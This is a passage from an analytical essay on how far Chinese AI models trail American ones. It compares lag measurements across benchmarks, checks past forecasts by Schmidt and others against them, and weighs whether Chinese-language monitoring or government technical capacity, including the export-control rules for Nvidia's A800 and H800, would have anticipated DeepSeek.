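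A third trend comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

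AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But two American models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. The figures cover only cybersecurity.

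AISI tested V4 Pro as well, so there are four answers for the same model.

| Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | American model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
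| CAISI's nine tests | Level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The lag was longest on tests that required long stretches of independent work or that the developer had not chosen. Two equally well-read people may therefore disagree about whether V4 Pro is two or eight months behind because they trust different tests.

### Gaps in percent

Many of the smallest gaps reported in the press are percentages instead of months. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The votes give each model a rating similar to a chess player's. The American model Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and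 the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

The percentage tells us almost nothing, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%. Only the difference in points has a meaning. Under the standard Elo formula from chess, the higher-rated model wins with probability

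1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400)).

For a difference of 39 points, this comes to 0.556, so voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons.

That is a modest lead, but Arena measures which answers people like, not how difficult a task each model can complete. When two models both answer an ordinary question well, the vote depends on taste. A model could be much better at breaking into computer networks and still win only slightly more often. In February 2025, R1's Arena rating was within 0.4% of the leading American model's. That is a gap of about six points, at which the American model would have won 51% of the time. On Epoch's index, R1 was about three points behind o1, or more than two months of progress at the usual rate.

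Other reports give the gap as a percentage on different scales. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, "the lowest on record". It can't have been the lowest on Arena, where R1 had come much closer 20 months earlier.

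By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47, which is 28% fewer. China Daily's figure seven weeks earlier was 3%. The difference arose partly because American companies had released better models, and partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method, adding benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

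An easy test can also hide a gap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek had seven Chinese and American models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of them produced one that worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, which the article describes as practically equal to Anthropic's best model. The two may well be equal for a business that needs a website, but the result is little help for estimating how soon China will have a model that can attack computer networks as well as the best American one.

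### Models that are not yet public

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, so they date American progress by public release. Companies often have better models that they haven't yet released. Epoch's table lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and released on 16 April 2025. So when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI had already shown a model whose released version scores more than seven points higher. If Epoch counted from announcements, China's lag behind o3 would be almost four months longer.

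ChinaTalk argues that public release dates understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to account for this, which would raise Epoch's average gap from seven months to nine. The two months are the author's personal estimate. A better estimate would require knowing when companies on both sides finished training their models, which they rarely disclose.

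The measured lag also reflects any help Chinese companies get from American models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate the gap without that help. According to ChinaTalk, the institute reasoned from past experience that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half. The remaining lead is close to the measured lag, but the institute had little evidence for the effect of distillation, some of it from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. ChinaTalk suspects the true benefit is larger, because Chinese companies can also buy, at a much lower price, training data that American laboratories have already used.

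### Where the nine months came from

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The article gives no calculation for this projection.

The November article starts with an estimate by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, and reports it as a gap of three to six months. An earlier article on the same study, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap at four months. The November article also cites an Epoch comparison that placed Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It then adds the expected effect of new American restrictions, relying partly on Reuters.

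The Reuters story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, has no estimate of the lag. According to its anonymous sources, Zhipu had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 in November, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. A new American rule restricting such access had taken effect on 19 November, but companies already providing it had 90 days to get licences.

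A simple calculation that neither article makes can turn these delays into an average lag of nine months. If a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind when it comes out, the company's lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. If the company needs a year between releases and each model is still three months behind when it comes out, the average lag becomes nine months. The national lag could be shorter, because it depends on whichever Chinese company has the best model at the time, and other companies might release theirs in between. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. But the lag could also be longer than this calculation suggests, since a company with less computing power might fall further behind with each model.

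The nine-month figure is therefore a reasonable guess about 2027, but it isn't evidence of how far behind China was in November 2026, when the most recent measurement in the article was a gap of six to seven months.

### What people said before DeepSeek

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030.

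Those were also the milestone years in the Chinese government's national AI plan, published that July. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* criticizes Americans for often mistaking China's stated ambitions for achievements, and Schmidt's forecast is a good example. The ECI does not go back far enough to check his first date, 2020. But no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, and in December 2025 China was still almost nine months behind. In fairness to Schmidt, "AI" in 2017 often meant technologies such as face recognition, in which Chinese companies were strong. He was wrong about the general-purpose models that people now mean by the term.

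Schmidt later chaired a national commission on AI, which warned in March 2021 that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. That warning was conditional and its deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call it wrong. Nicolas Chaillan went further that October, just after resigning as the US Air Force's first chief software officer. He told the Financial Times that the United States had no chance of competing with China over the next 15 to 20 years and that the contest was already over. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 months later, and every frontier model in Epoch's data since 2023 has been American.

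These errors matter because people tend to remember only the errors made just before R1. Schmidt and Chaillan, both American insiders, expected too much of China. More information about what Chinese laboratories could do might have lowered their estimates.

By 2023 the prevailing error had reversed, even among people who read Chinese. In a June article in Foreign Affairs, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that American regulation would not hand the lead to China, because Chinese language models were weaker than their publicity suggested and relied heavily on research from abroad. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

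Epoch's data begin in January 2023, so they can't show whether Chinese models in June 2023 really resembled American models from 2020 or 2021. If China had stayed at least two years behind, it would have matched GPT-4 in March 2025 at the earliest, but it did so ten months sooner. Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, scores about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. It came out in November 2023, eleven months after Epoch's date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the end of November 2022. Toner, Xiao and Ding may have described the state of Chinese models correctly, but readers who treated two or three years as a lasting lead would have greatly underestimated how fast China would catch up.

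### Schmidt's three answers in 2024

Schmidt made the same kind of error a year later, with less excuse. In May 2024 he said the United States was two to three years ahead of China. That month a Chinese model passed GPT-4, and the longest lag in Epoch's data is 14 months. Against that lag, he overstated the American lead by 10 to 22 months. The best American model in Epoch's table at the time was Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 132.33 points, and DeepSeek passed that score by January 2025 at the latest.

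By late 2024 he put the gap at less than a year. In a television interview that December, he said some Chinese programs, including DeepSeek, seemed to have caught up.

If the lag had fallen from two or three years to nothing between May and December, Chinese companies would have made roughly two and a half to three and a half years of American progress in seven months. It is much more likely that Schmidt was wrong in May. The measured lag also fell, but by less. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, scores 129.26, a level American models had clearly passed in May. By that score, China was about seven months behind in mid-December.

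"Within a year" was therefore right, but "caught up" was an overstatement if only fully released Chinese models are counted. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November, though, and when it released the finished model in January, the lag fell to between one and four months, depending on how it is counted. The lag five weeks after Schmidt's last estimate of 2024 was closer to that estimate than to the measured lag at the time he made it.

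After the sell-off, Schmidt argued in a Washington Post op-ed that DeepSeek marked a turning point in the global AI race and that the United States needed to do more with open-source AI. He had already named DeepSeek a month earlier as a company that seemed to have caught up, which suggests that the op-ed was not a reaction to being surprised by R1. He revised his estimate of China's lag most between May and December 2024, before most investors had heard of DeepSeek.

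### Errors in both directions

Estimates from 2026 have been closer to the measurements. In February, *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, an article in the newsletter Recode China AI, put Chinese laboratories within three months of the top American models. Epoch's average for open-weight models this year is four months, and a small error in the scores could explain the difference. David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months includes both Epoch's long-run average and CAISI's result for V4 Pro.

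| Date | Statement | Measured for comparison | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt: China level by 2020, better by 2025 | Almost 9 months behind in December 2025 | Expected too much of China |
| October 2021 | Chaillan: the United States has already lost | 14 months behind in May 2024 | Expected too much |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: at least two or three years behind | China passed GPT-4 14 months after its release | Too little, if read as a forecast |
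| May 2024 | Schmidt: two to three years behind | At most 14 months | Too little |
| Late 2024 | Schmidt: less than a year behind | About 7 months | None |
| December 2024 | Schmidt: some Chinese programs seem to have caught up | About 7 months, then 1 to 4 with R1 | Too much, but by less after R1 |
| February 2026 | Recode China AI: within three months | 4 months on average for open-weight models in 2026 | Too small to establish |
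| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro: about two months behind | 5 to 8 months | Too much |

Three of these statements clearly overestimated China, two underestimated it, and Schmidt's December 2024 claim overestimated it when he made it but was nearly right soon after. These are well-known statements, not a random sample, so the count can't establish which error is more common, but it does rule out the idea that Western observers have consistently underestimated China.

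Both dismissive estimates date from the year and a half before R1, when DeepSeek was building its reputation among specialists. One came from a former technology executive and the other from researchers who followed Chinese AI closely and had asked Chinese scientists for their opinion. Those scientists could follow their field without translation, but their answer also turned out to be a poor prediction of the next two years.

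## The view that too few people were reading Chinese sources

Before DeepSeek existed, William Hannas was warning that Americans read too little Chinese science. He had been the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open-source material before he moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) argue in *China's Advanced AI Research* that nobody can track Chinese technology without Chinese-language sources, and that most of the valuable material is written in Chinese characters, which frustrated analysts call "soft encryption." They found almost no data-driven research by American and European observers on China's efforts to build general AI, and research that used Chinese sources was especially scarce.

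Their argument also applies to overestimates. They worry about Americans who take Chinese boasts at face value and demand a crash program in response, as happened in the 1950s and 1960s over an alleged "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Schmidt's 2017 forecast, which matched the milestones in a Chinese government plan, is the kind of mistake that closer reading of Chinese sources might prevent.

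### The argument applied to DeepSeek

Soon after R1 came out, The Cipher Brief published an essay claiming that "the signs were there, if one knew where to look". Its main evidence is that Chinese media had been profiling DeepSeek since 2023. The essay also argues that local policy would have narrowed the search among China's many technology companies. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, which runs China's largest program of "computing vouchers", reimbursing developers of AI models for up to 250 million yuan (about $34.2 million) of computing power a year. An analyst who followed such policies would have known to watch the city's start-ups, though the list would still have been long.

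The essay concedes that SemiAnalysis and others in the private sector were already writing about DeepSeek. It mainly criticizes the intelligence agencies, which apparently had not moved from initial research to warning policymakers. The author infers this from senior officials' surprise and admits that much of the agencies' work is classified.

Amy Zegart, who studies technology and national security at Stanford University, makes a broader argument about what she calls strategic technical surprise. She worries that China could gain an advantage from a technology the United States didn't see coming, and that the United States might then be unable to catch up. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2025), she called DeepSeek a "near miss" of this kind. She and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, had argued in a Fox News opinion piece that R1 caught the United States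 off guard but was unlikely to give China a lasting advantage.

Rice and Zegart argue that American spy agencies have historically looked outward and so never became good at comparing foreign technology with American technology. They see this, rather than language, as the source of the problem. An analyst might read every Chinese paper on reasoning models and still not know how close the Chinese models came to OpenAI's unreleased work. In the Hoover interview, Zegart recommended better mathematics teaching, more computing power for universities and closer work with allies. Her account is therefore good evidence of how serious a technical surprise could be, but it only partly supports the view that Americans should have read more Chinese.

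### What Chinese readers learned first

The view is strongest when applied to information about DeepSeek itself. Readers of Chinese could learn the size of the company's chip stock about 15 months before English readers could, and Liang's aims about 18 months before, from the first of his two interviews with 36Kr. The interview also covered how he hired and how few Chinese companies had as many advanced processors.

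ChinaTalk describes a stark shift in tone between Liang's two interviews. In the second, he put more weight on proving to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams were capable of "hardcore innovation". A Western analyst who read both would have had a reason to doubt that Chinese companies were content to copy American ones.

Some of the information that looks distinctive in retrospect would not have helped an analyst tell DeepSeek from its competitors. The Chinese news outlet The Paper reported that DeepSeek preferred candidates born around 1998 with no more than five years of work experience, but ChinaTalk notes that other Chinese AI labs hired the same sort of people.

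### What the remedies would involve

Hannas and his colleagues designed a system they call a watchboard and built a pilot version. Analysts first use websites, conference programs and Chinese academic journals to build a database of the Chinese organizations and scientists working toward general AI. They then choose 100 to 200 search terms, including the names of selected scientists. Software periodically searches for these terms in the database, in a much larger collection of scholarly papers in several languages, and on the web and news services. It alerts analysts to new material, and they judge whether it matters.

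The pilot was meant to establish who in China was taking which steps toward general AI. Its designers left measuring progress for later, partly because nobody agreed on what would count as general AI. An analyst could have learned of DeepSeek from such a watchboard in 2023, but could not have used it to predict how good the company's models would be in 2025.

Hannas and colleagues report one success and one failure from their early efforts. A 2017 survey of the world's general-AI projects had dropped Xiamen University, where an earlier project had ended in 2011. In 2021 the team found a new AI institute at the university, along with 93 papers that its researchers had written with colleagues at the technology company Tencent. The team concluded that Xiamen was probably returning to the field, although they did not find a "hot" research program there. This was a modest success, and the Chinese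 models that have since come closest to the frontier came from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Hannas and his colleagues had until recently overlooked developments in Wuhan that they considered at least as important as those in Xiamen. One school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other Chinese organization in 2015, and the second most in 2020. The team blames the lack of a robust monitoring system. There was more material than a small team could search by hand. A language barrier cannot explain why they missed it, because they read Chinese and were looking for exactly this kind of activity.

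Hannas has also called for a permanent government body to do this work for all of science and technology. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, points out that the United States carried out more than two-thirds of the world's research and development in 1960 and does less than a third today. The world's scientific and technical literature has grown tenfold since 1980. Hannas told The Washington Times (2023) that the center should be outside the intelligence community. He criticized that community, including himself as a former member, for failing to take foreign science seriously.

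People who hold this view usually cite China's own system as the model. CSET estimates that some 100,000 people in China collect and analyze information about foreign science and technology, though in 2022 CSET's Dewey Murdick told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the figure was more than 60,000. Hannas and his colleagues write that the Chinese effort is two or three orders of magnitude larger than the American one. If they are comparing staff, 100,000 people in China would imply 100 to 1,000 in the United States. But they also write that the Chinese network is used less for early warning than for finding technology worth acquiring, so its size is weak evidence that a similar American system would prevent surprises.

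The Cipher Brief's essay proposes turning an existing office under the Director of National Intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, with the authority to combine open and secret sources, plan what the agencies collect, and deal with private companies. The National Intelligence Council, a separate body of senior analysts, would regularly assess which emerging technologies mattered most for American security and competitiveness, and brief Congress and the public once a year. The CIA and other agencies would then move resources to match those assessments.

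The essay also recommends letting analysts talk more freely to American companies. They must meet onerous requirements before contacting people in industry, because the intelligence community treats such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". An engineer at an American laboratory could have told an analyst whether DeepSeek's claims about V2 were credible, even if neither of them knew Chinese. Although the essay relies on Chinese press coverage to argue that the agencies missed something, it does not recommend that they hire more people who can read Chinese.

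A different proposal is to make translations available outside the government. For decades the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, part of the CIA, translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and speeches, and researchers and journalists could buy or consult many of its reports. In 2013 the CIA ended the service that supplied the translations to universities and libraries. In *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, Cheng (2020) complained that people could reach material from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's successor only on government-approved computers. In a ChinaTalk podcast episode described in Schneider's *The CIA's China Capabilities*, Dennis Wilder also called for the government to bring back the old service and hire people who have lived in China.

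*The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this proposal. Morris wants Congress to move the work from the CIA to the Library of Congress, which would run a "National Foreign Information Repository" for approved universities, nonprofits and think tanks. To avoid copyright problems, it could publish excerpts and summaries instead of complete articles. Morris expects the objection that software can now translate Chinese cheaply. He replies that readers cannot tell from a translation whether a text is official guidance or one officer's speculation, and that human analysts are still needed for this.

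Morris is writing about the Chinese military, whose textbooks are often out of date and which has been withdrawing some of its journals and newspapers from foreign readers. DeepSeek, by contrast, published its main technical results in English, and its founder gave interviews to a business outlet. A public translation service might have made those interviews available to American researchers months earlier, if its editors had chosen them from everything else that appeared in Chinese. Morris's list of people who would get access does not include investors, who reacted most visibly to R1. He claims only that better sources might have helped explain China's 2021 test of a nuclear-capable orbital weapon, not that they would have let the United States foresee it.

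### How well known DeepSeek was in China

People in China's AI industry also seem not to have seen R1 coming, which is evidence against the view that Western ignorance of Chinese sources caused the surprise. ChinaTalk reported on 28 January 2025 that people in the industry had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. After the release of V3 and R1, Chinese journalists and researchers were asking who the company was, just as Americans were.

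"Rarely" may be too strong, because the price war of May 2024 drew in China's largest technology companies, whose managers must have known about DeepSeek by then. But a competitor could take DeepSeek's prices seriously without expecting it to match OpenAI's best reasoning model eight months later. The profiles from 2023 do not prove that the industry was paying attention, since the press can write admiringly about a start-up that most people in the industry ignore.

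Better evidence comes from the closed meeting of 26 January 2025. Shixiang, a venture capital firm spun out of Sequoia China, had invited dozens of AI researchers, investors and other insiders to discuss DeepSeek. According to the published summary, there was little high-quality information about the company, which was a "mysterious eastern force". The invitees worked in the same industry and needed no translation.

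The participants' discussion of chips shows how little information they had. The head of the American company Scale AI had claimed that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips. The participants dismissed this and, citing public information, put the number at 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s. They also said that DeepSeek had bought no chips in breach of the rules, but the summary gives no evidence for that. An analyst in Washington who had read everything in Chinese would have known about as much as they did.

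Participants also said that outsiders had believed China was two years behind, but that R1 showed the gap was three to nine months. Chinese researchers had held a similar view too, since they were the source of the estimate of two or three years that Toner, Xiao and Ding reported in 2023.

The fact that people in China were also surprised does not refute the case for monitoring. An intelligence analyst could catalog every laboratory in the country as a full-time job, which a Chinese engineer has no reason to do, and so might have known more about DeepSeek than most people in the Chinese industry did. But besides reading Chinese, the analyst would have had to study hundreds of companies systematically and have a way to rank them.

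### How people who knew China judged it

Viola Zhou covers Chinese technology for the publication Rest of World, a job that involves following material most Americans cannot read. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that before DeepSeek, she too had believed the stereotype that China's best students and researchers tend to end up in the United States. This is one reporter's account of her own beliefs, but it is unusually useful because she had nothing to gain by admitting it.

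Zhou also explained why reporting on these companies is hard even for someone who knows Chinese. Chinese technology founders avoid attention because it is bad for them. They are especially nervous about foreign reporters, who may turn anything they say into a story about rivalry with America. Few foreign outlets can get visas for their journalists, and China does not usually let its own citizens work as foreign correspondents there. Zhou does most of her reporting from abroad, by phone and online.

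Zegart and Johnston later tested the stereotype by studying the 223 contributors listed on five DeepSeek papers. In the Hoover interview, Zegart said she and Johnston had found detailed information on 201 of them. More than half had trained only in China. Another 49 had spent time in the United States, most for just a year. Johnston collected much of this with AI tools that searched the internet for the authors' names. An American could have started the same project before R1 with the author lists of DeepSeek's earlier papers.

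Zegart's interviewer, the China specialist Elizabeth Economy, described a meeting in southern California where she and some other China experts had not expected DeepSeek's success, while people from American AI companies said they had been tracking it for some time. Computer scientists at Stanford had told Zegart much the same. Both accounts are anecdotes, and people who claim afterward that they saw something coming are not always right. Zegart's colleagues had supposedly followed DeepSeek for a couple of years, but the company was only about a year and a half old. Still, in both cases the people who claimed not to be surprised had technical expertise, and those who admitted surprise included China experts.

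*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) argues that China watchers lacked imagination because they assumed that progress in AI depended on having the most advanced chips. They did not consider that engineers with inferior chips might write software to suit them, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3. This was an old technique that had fallen out of fashion as computing power became cheaper. Talking to a programmer might have corrected the assumption, but knowing Chinese better would not have.

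*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), published in the month R1 came out, provided a more direct test. It collected statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone could lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a research institute in Beijing, compared China's achievements with such models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal was to reach the moon. The team also reviewed 63 Chinese papers on the subject and selected 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses. They named ten institutions and companies in the selection as examples of China's leaders in general AI, but DeepSeek was not one of the ten.

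They concluded that American companies had bet too heavily on language models, and that China might gain an advantage by also supporting alternatives such as AI modeled on the brain. OpenAI's o1 had improved at reasoning, but they thought such improvements did not make up for the lack of a real "reasoning engine". DeepSeek matched o1 with a language model that same month.

Hannas and his colleagues set out to find criticism of language models, acknowledged that China was also investing heavily in them, and were asking about a more distant goal, so it would be unfair to treat their report as a failed forecast of R1. But their reading led them to prominent scientists at state-backed institutes, who published a lot and spoke often about national strategy. A young company that said little in public and worked on the same kind of model as the Americans was easy to overlook in that material.

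Supporters of more monitoring can reply that people who read Chinese expected China to be competent, even if they did not expect DeepSeek to succeed. Hannas took China's ambitions in advanced research seriously in his 2022 report, when many Americans still thought of Chinese companies as imitators. ChinaTalk went further and named DeepSeek as the laboratory to watch two months before the sell-off. But the reply does not hold for Toner, Xiao and Ding, who had thought China weaker than it looked. A general expectation of competence also gave little guidance about where to look. An official who had relied on Hannas's work would have been less shocked that a Chinese laboratory could match OpenAI, but might have been watching brain research institutes instead of DeepSeek.

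## The view that the facts were in English and institutions did not use them

DeepSeek's technical reports were free and in English, and specialists noticed them early. On this view, large institutions either did not understand them or did not pass them on to decision-makers.

Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, made this argument to a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025), he points out that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was no secret, yet DeepSeek caught Washington off guard. He blames "a lack of institutional technical capability". He complains that the government's first reaction depended entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its models could do. A competent government team could have tested V3 and R1 within days.

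He wants a dedicated team with five tasks:

- predicting what unreleased models will be able to do, using published research, code, model parameters and indirect signs;
- interpreting the specifications, built-in software and manufacturing disclosures of foreign chips;
- combining information from the intelligence agencies with information from the leading American AI companies;
- forecasting the consequences for national security, especially in cyber and biological threats;
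- advising on policies that depend on technical detail, such as the limits used in export controls.

The first task is the most relevant to R1. Such a team could have tried DeepSeek's preview in November 2024 and read about the R1 models in the V3 report in December, which would have given officials up to two months' warning. From the third task, officials might have learned how close DeepSeek was to the best American models, including unreleased ones whose abilities are known to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to outsiders.

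Fist gives a small example of the analysis he has in mind in his footnotes. He treats V3 as roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took an estimated 3.65 × 10²⁵ operations to train. V3's reported size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or one-eleventh as many. An official could have used this comparison to judge how unusual V3's efficiency was, although the V3 estimate depends on DeepSeek's own report of how much data it used.

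Staffing the team would be hard. Fist wants people who have worked on the largest models, and says they are often in their twenties and almost entirely outside government. He contrasts the median age of federal scientists and engineers, which is over 45, with 25 for the Manhattan Project and 28 for the Apollo program. Age is a rough measure of experience, and his source for the Manhattan Project figure is a post on X. He suggests housing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can hire flexibly and pay relatively well, perhaps within its AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI.

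Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, largely agrees about the weakness. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he calls the government's ability to understand emerging technology "nascent". He thinks it improved during his four years there and worries that it has since declined, because some of the intelligence agencies' sharpest people have left. He wants a change like that of the early Cold War, when the United States built whole agencies to collect and analyze intelligence from space.

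### The Huawei phone

Fist compares DeepSeek with an earlier surprise. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G. American sanctions had forced Huawei to switch off 5G in its recent flagship phones, which used processors from the American company Qualcomm. According to TheEnergyMag's *Did Bitcoin Mining Help Expedite Huawei’s Kirin Chip Comeback?* (2023), a Chinese review site found that the new phone's processor was labeled CN, for mainland China, whereas Huawei's processors before the sanctions were labeled TW, for Taiwan.

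TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined the phone in its Ottawa laboratory. *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* identifies the chip's manufacturer as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and the process as N+2, SMIC's second generation of 7-nanometer technology. A smaller nanometer number generally means that more transistors fit into the same area. The most advanced factories print such fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, but the United States had worked to keep extreme ultraviolet machines from SMIC. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and restricted American tools and components for Chinese factories that could make advanced chips, as BIS (2022) explained in a public briefing. Less than a year later, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced chip from a Chinese factory.

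Much of this was foreseeable from English-language sources. SMIC had said it was developing a process called N+1 that could compete with 7-nanometer chips and did not need extreme ultraviolet machines. In July 2022, more than a year before the phone, TechInsights found an N+1 chip inside a Bitcoin-mining computer. Non-subscribers could read about the discovery on consumer technology sites, for example in PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs*. In July 2023, Reuters reported that Huawei was planning a new 5G phone that year and that industry sources expected SMIC to make the chip.

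An attentive official should have known that SMIC could make some kind of 7-nanometer chip, but could reasonably have doubted that it was ready to supply a flagship phone. A Bitcoin-mining chip performs one simple calculation repeatedly, while a phone processor does many different things and needs fast built-in memory. Nextpit noted that the mining chip had no such memory and was not meant for the mass market. When the phone arrived at its laboratory, TechInsights itself said that finding built-in memory and a 5G chip would mark a big milestone. Reuters had also expected Huawei to use N+1, the older process.

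The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that the chip had also surprised analysts, so the failure was not only the government's. How surprised officials were is harder to establish, because Fist names none. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CBS News that the chip was "not nearly as good" as American ones and years behind them, which she took as evidence that the controls were working (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). She may have been right about the chip, but it could be years behind the best American one and still have arrived earlier than American officials expected.

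### The limits that the H800 passed

The chips DeepSeek used to train V3 are a better test of whether the government knew something and failed to act. BIS's October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The exchange speed mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results.

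Nvidia kept its chips for China powerful but slowed their connections. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives connection speeds of 400 gigabytes a second for the A800, Nvidia's replacement for the A100, and 300 for the H800. A chipmaker could "just turn down one lever", as Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk, and sell China a chip that was still excellent in every other respect.

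The strongest version of the accusation is that regulators knew within about a month that the limit was wrong and took about a year to correct it. It comes from TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025), a summary of an interview with Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND. The summary is a poor source for such a specific claim because it cites no document and attributes Heim's views to a "Leonard Tian".

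Better sources support most of the claim. On 21 November 2022, 45 days after the rules took effect, the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (2022) reported in English that the A800 had the same internal performance as the A100 but slower connections to other chips. Any official responsible for the rules could therefore have read about the workaround. BIS announced its correction on 17 October 2023, 330 days after that article. BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and began judging chips by criteria that included total performance and performance relative to size. According to CSET, BIS had concluded that the modified chips could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

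None of this establishes what BIS officials believed in November 2022. In its briefing that October, the agency said it planned to propose its limits in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. It probably would not have planned this if it already thought one of the limits was badly chosen. Officials may also have known that the A800 existed but needed months to work out how good it was for training. The delay is well documented, but Heim's "within a month" is unconfirmed.

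Heim attributes the delay to a shortage of technical expertise in the agencies. Buchanan's account suggests this explanation is incomplete. He and a few colleagues knew the technology well and were already convinced that computing power was decisive when they arrived at the White House in 2021. They still got the limit wrong, and he now says they should have used the 2023 measure from the start. He also found the process slow even when the technical argument was settled. In one meeting, someone answered him by saying that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but that this was practice. He thinks some of that caution is fair when a rule affects a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and cuts off a country the size of China. He adds that Nvidia was unhappy with the policy.

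Rhodium Group, a research firm, considers the correction quick for a regulator, since BIS recognized the fault and substantially revised its limits within about a year. That may be true, but a year was a long time for a company buying chips. Raimondo later warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to make it useful for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day", though her department had not shown that it could act that fast.

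Whether Fist's proposed team would have helped depends on the cause of the delay. If officials did not understand the A800, the team could have explained it to them. If they understood it and were waiting for lawyers, other departments or industry, the team's analysis would not have shortened the delay, even if it was correct. The Institute for Progress seems to recognize part of this problem. In a paper on the H20, a later Nvidia chip sold to China, it asked for a White House team to respond to threats as well as monitor them.

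### How long technical news takes to reach Washington

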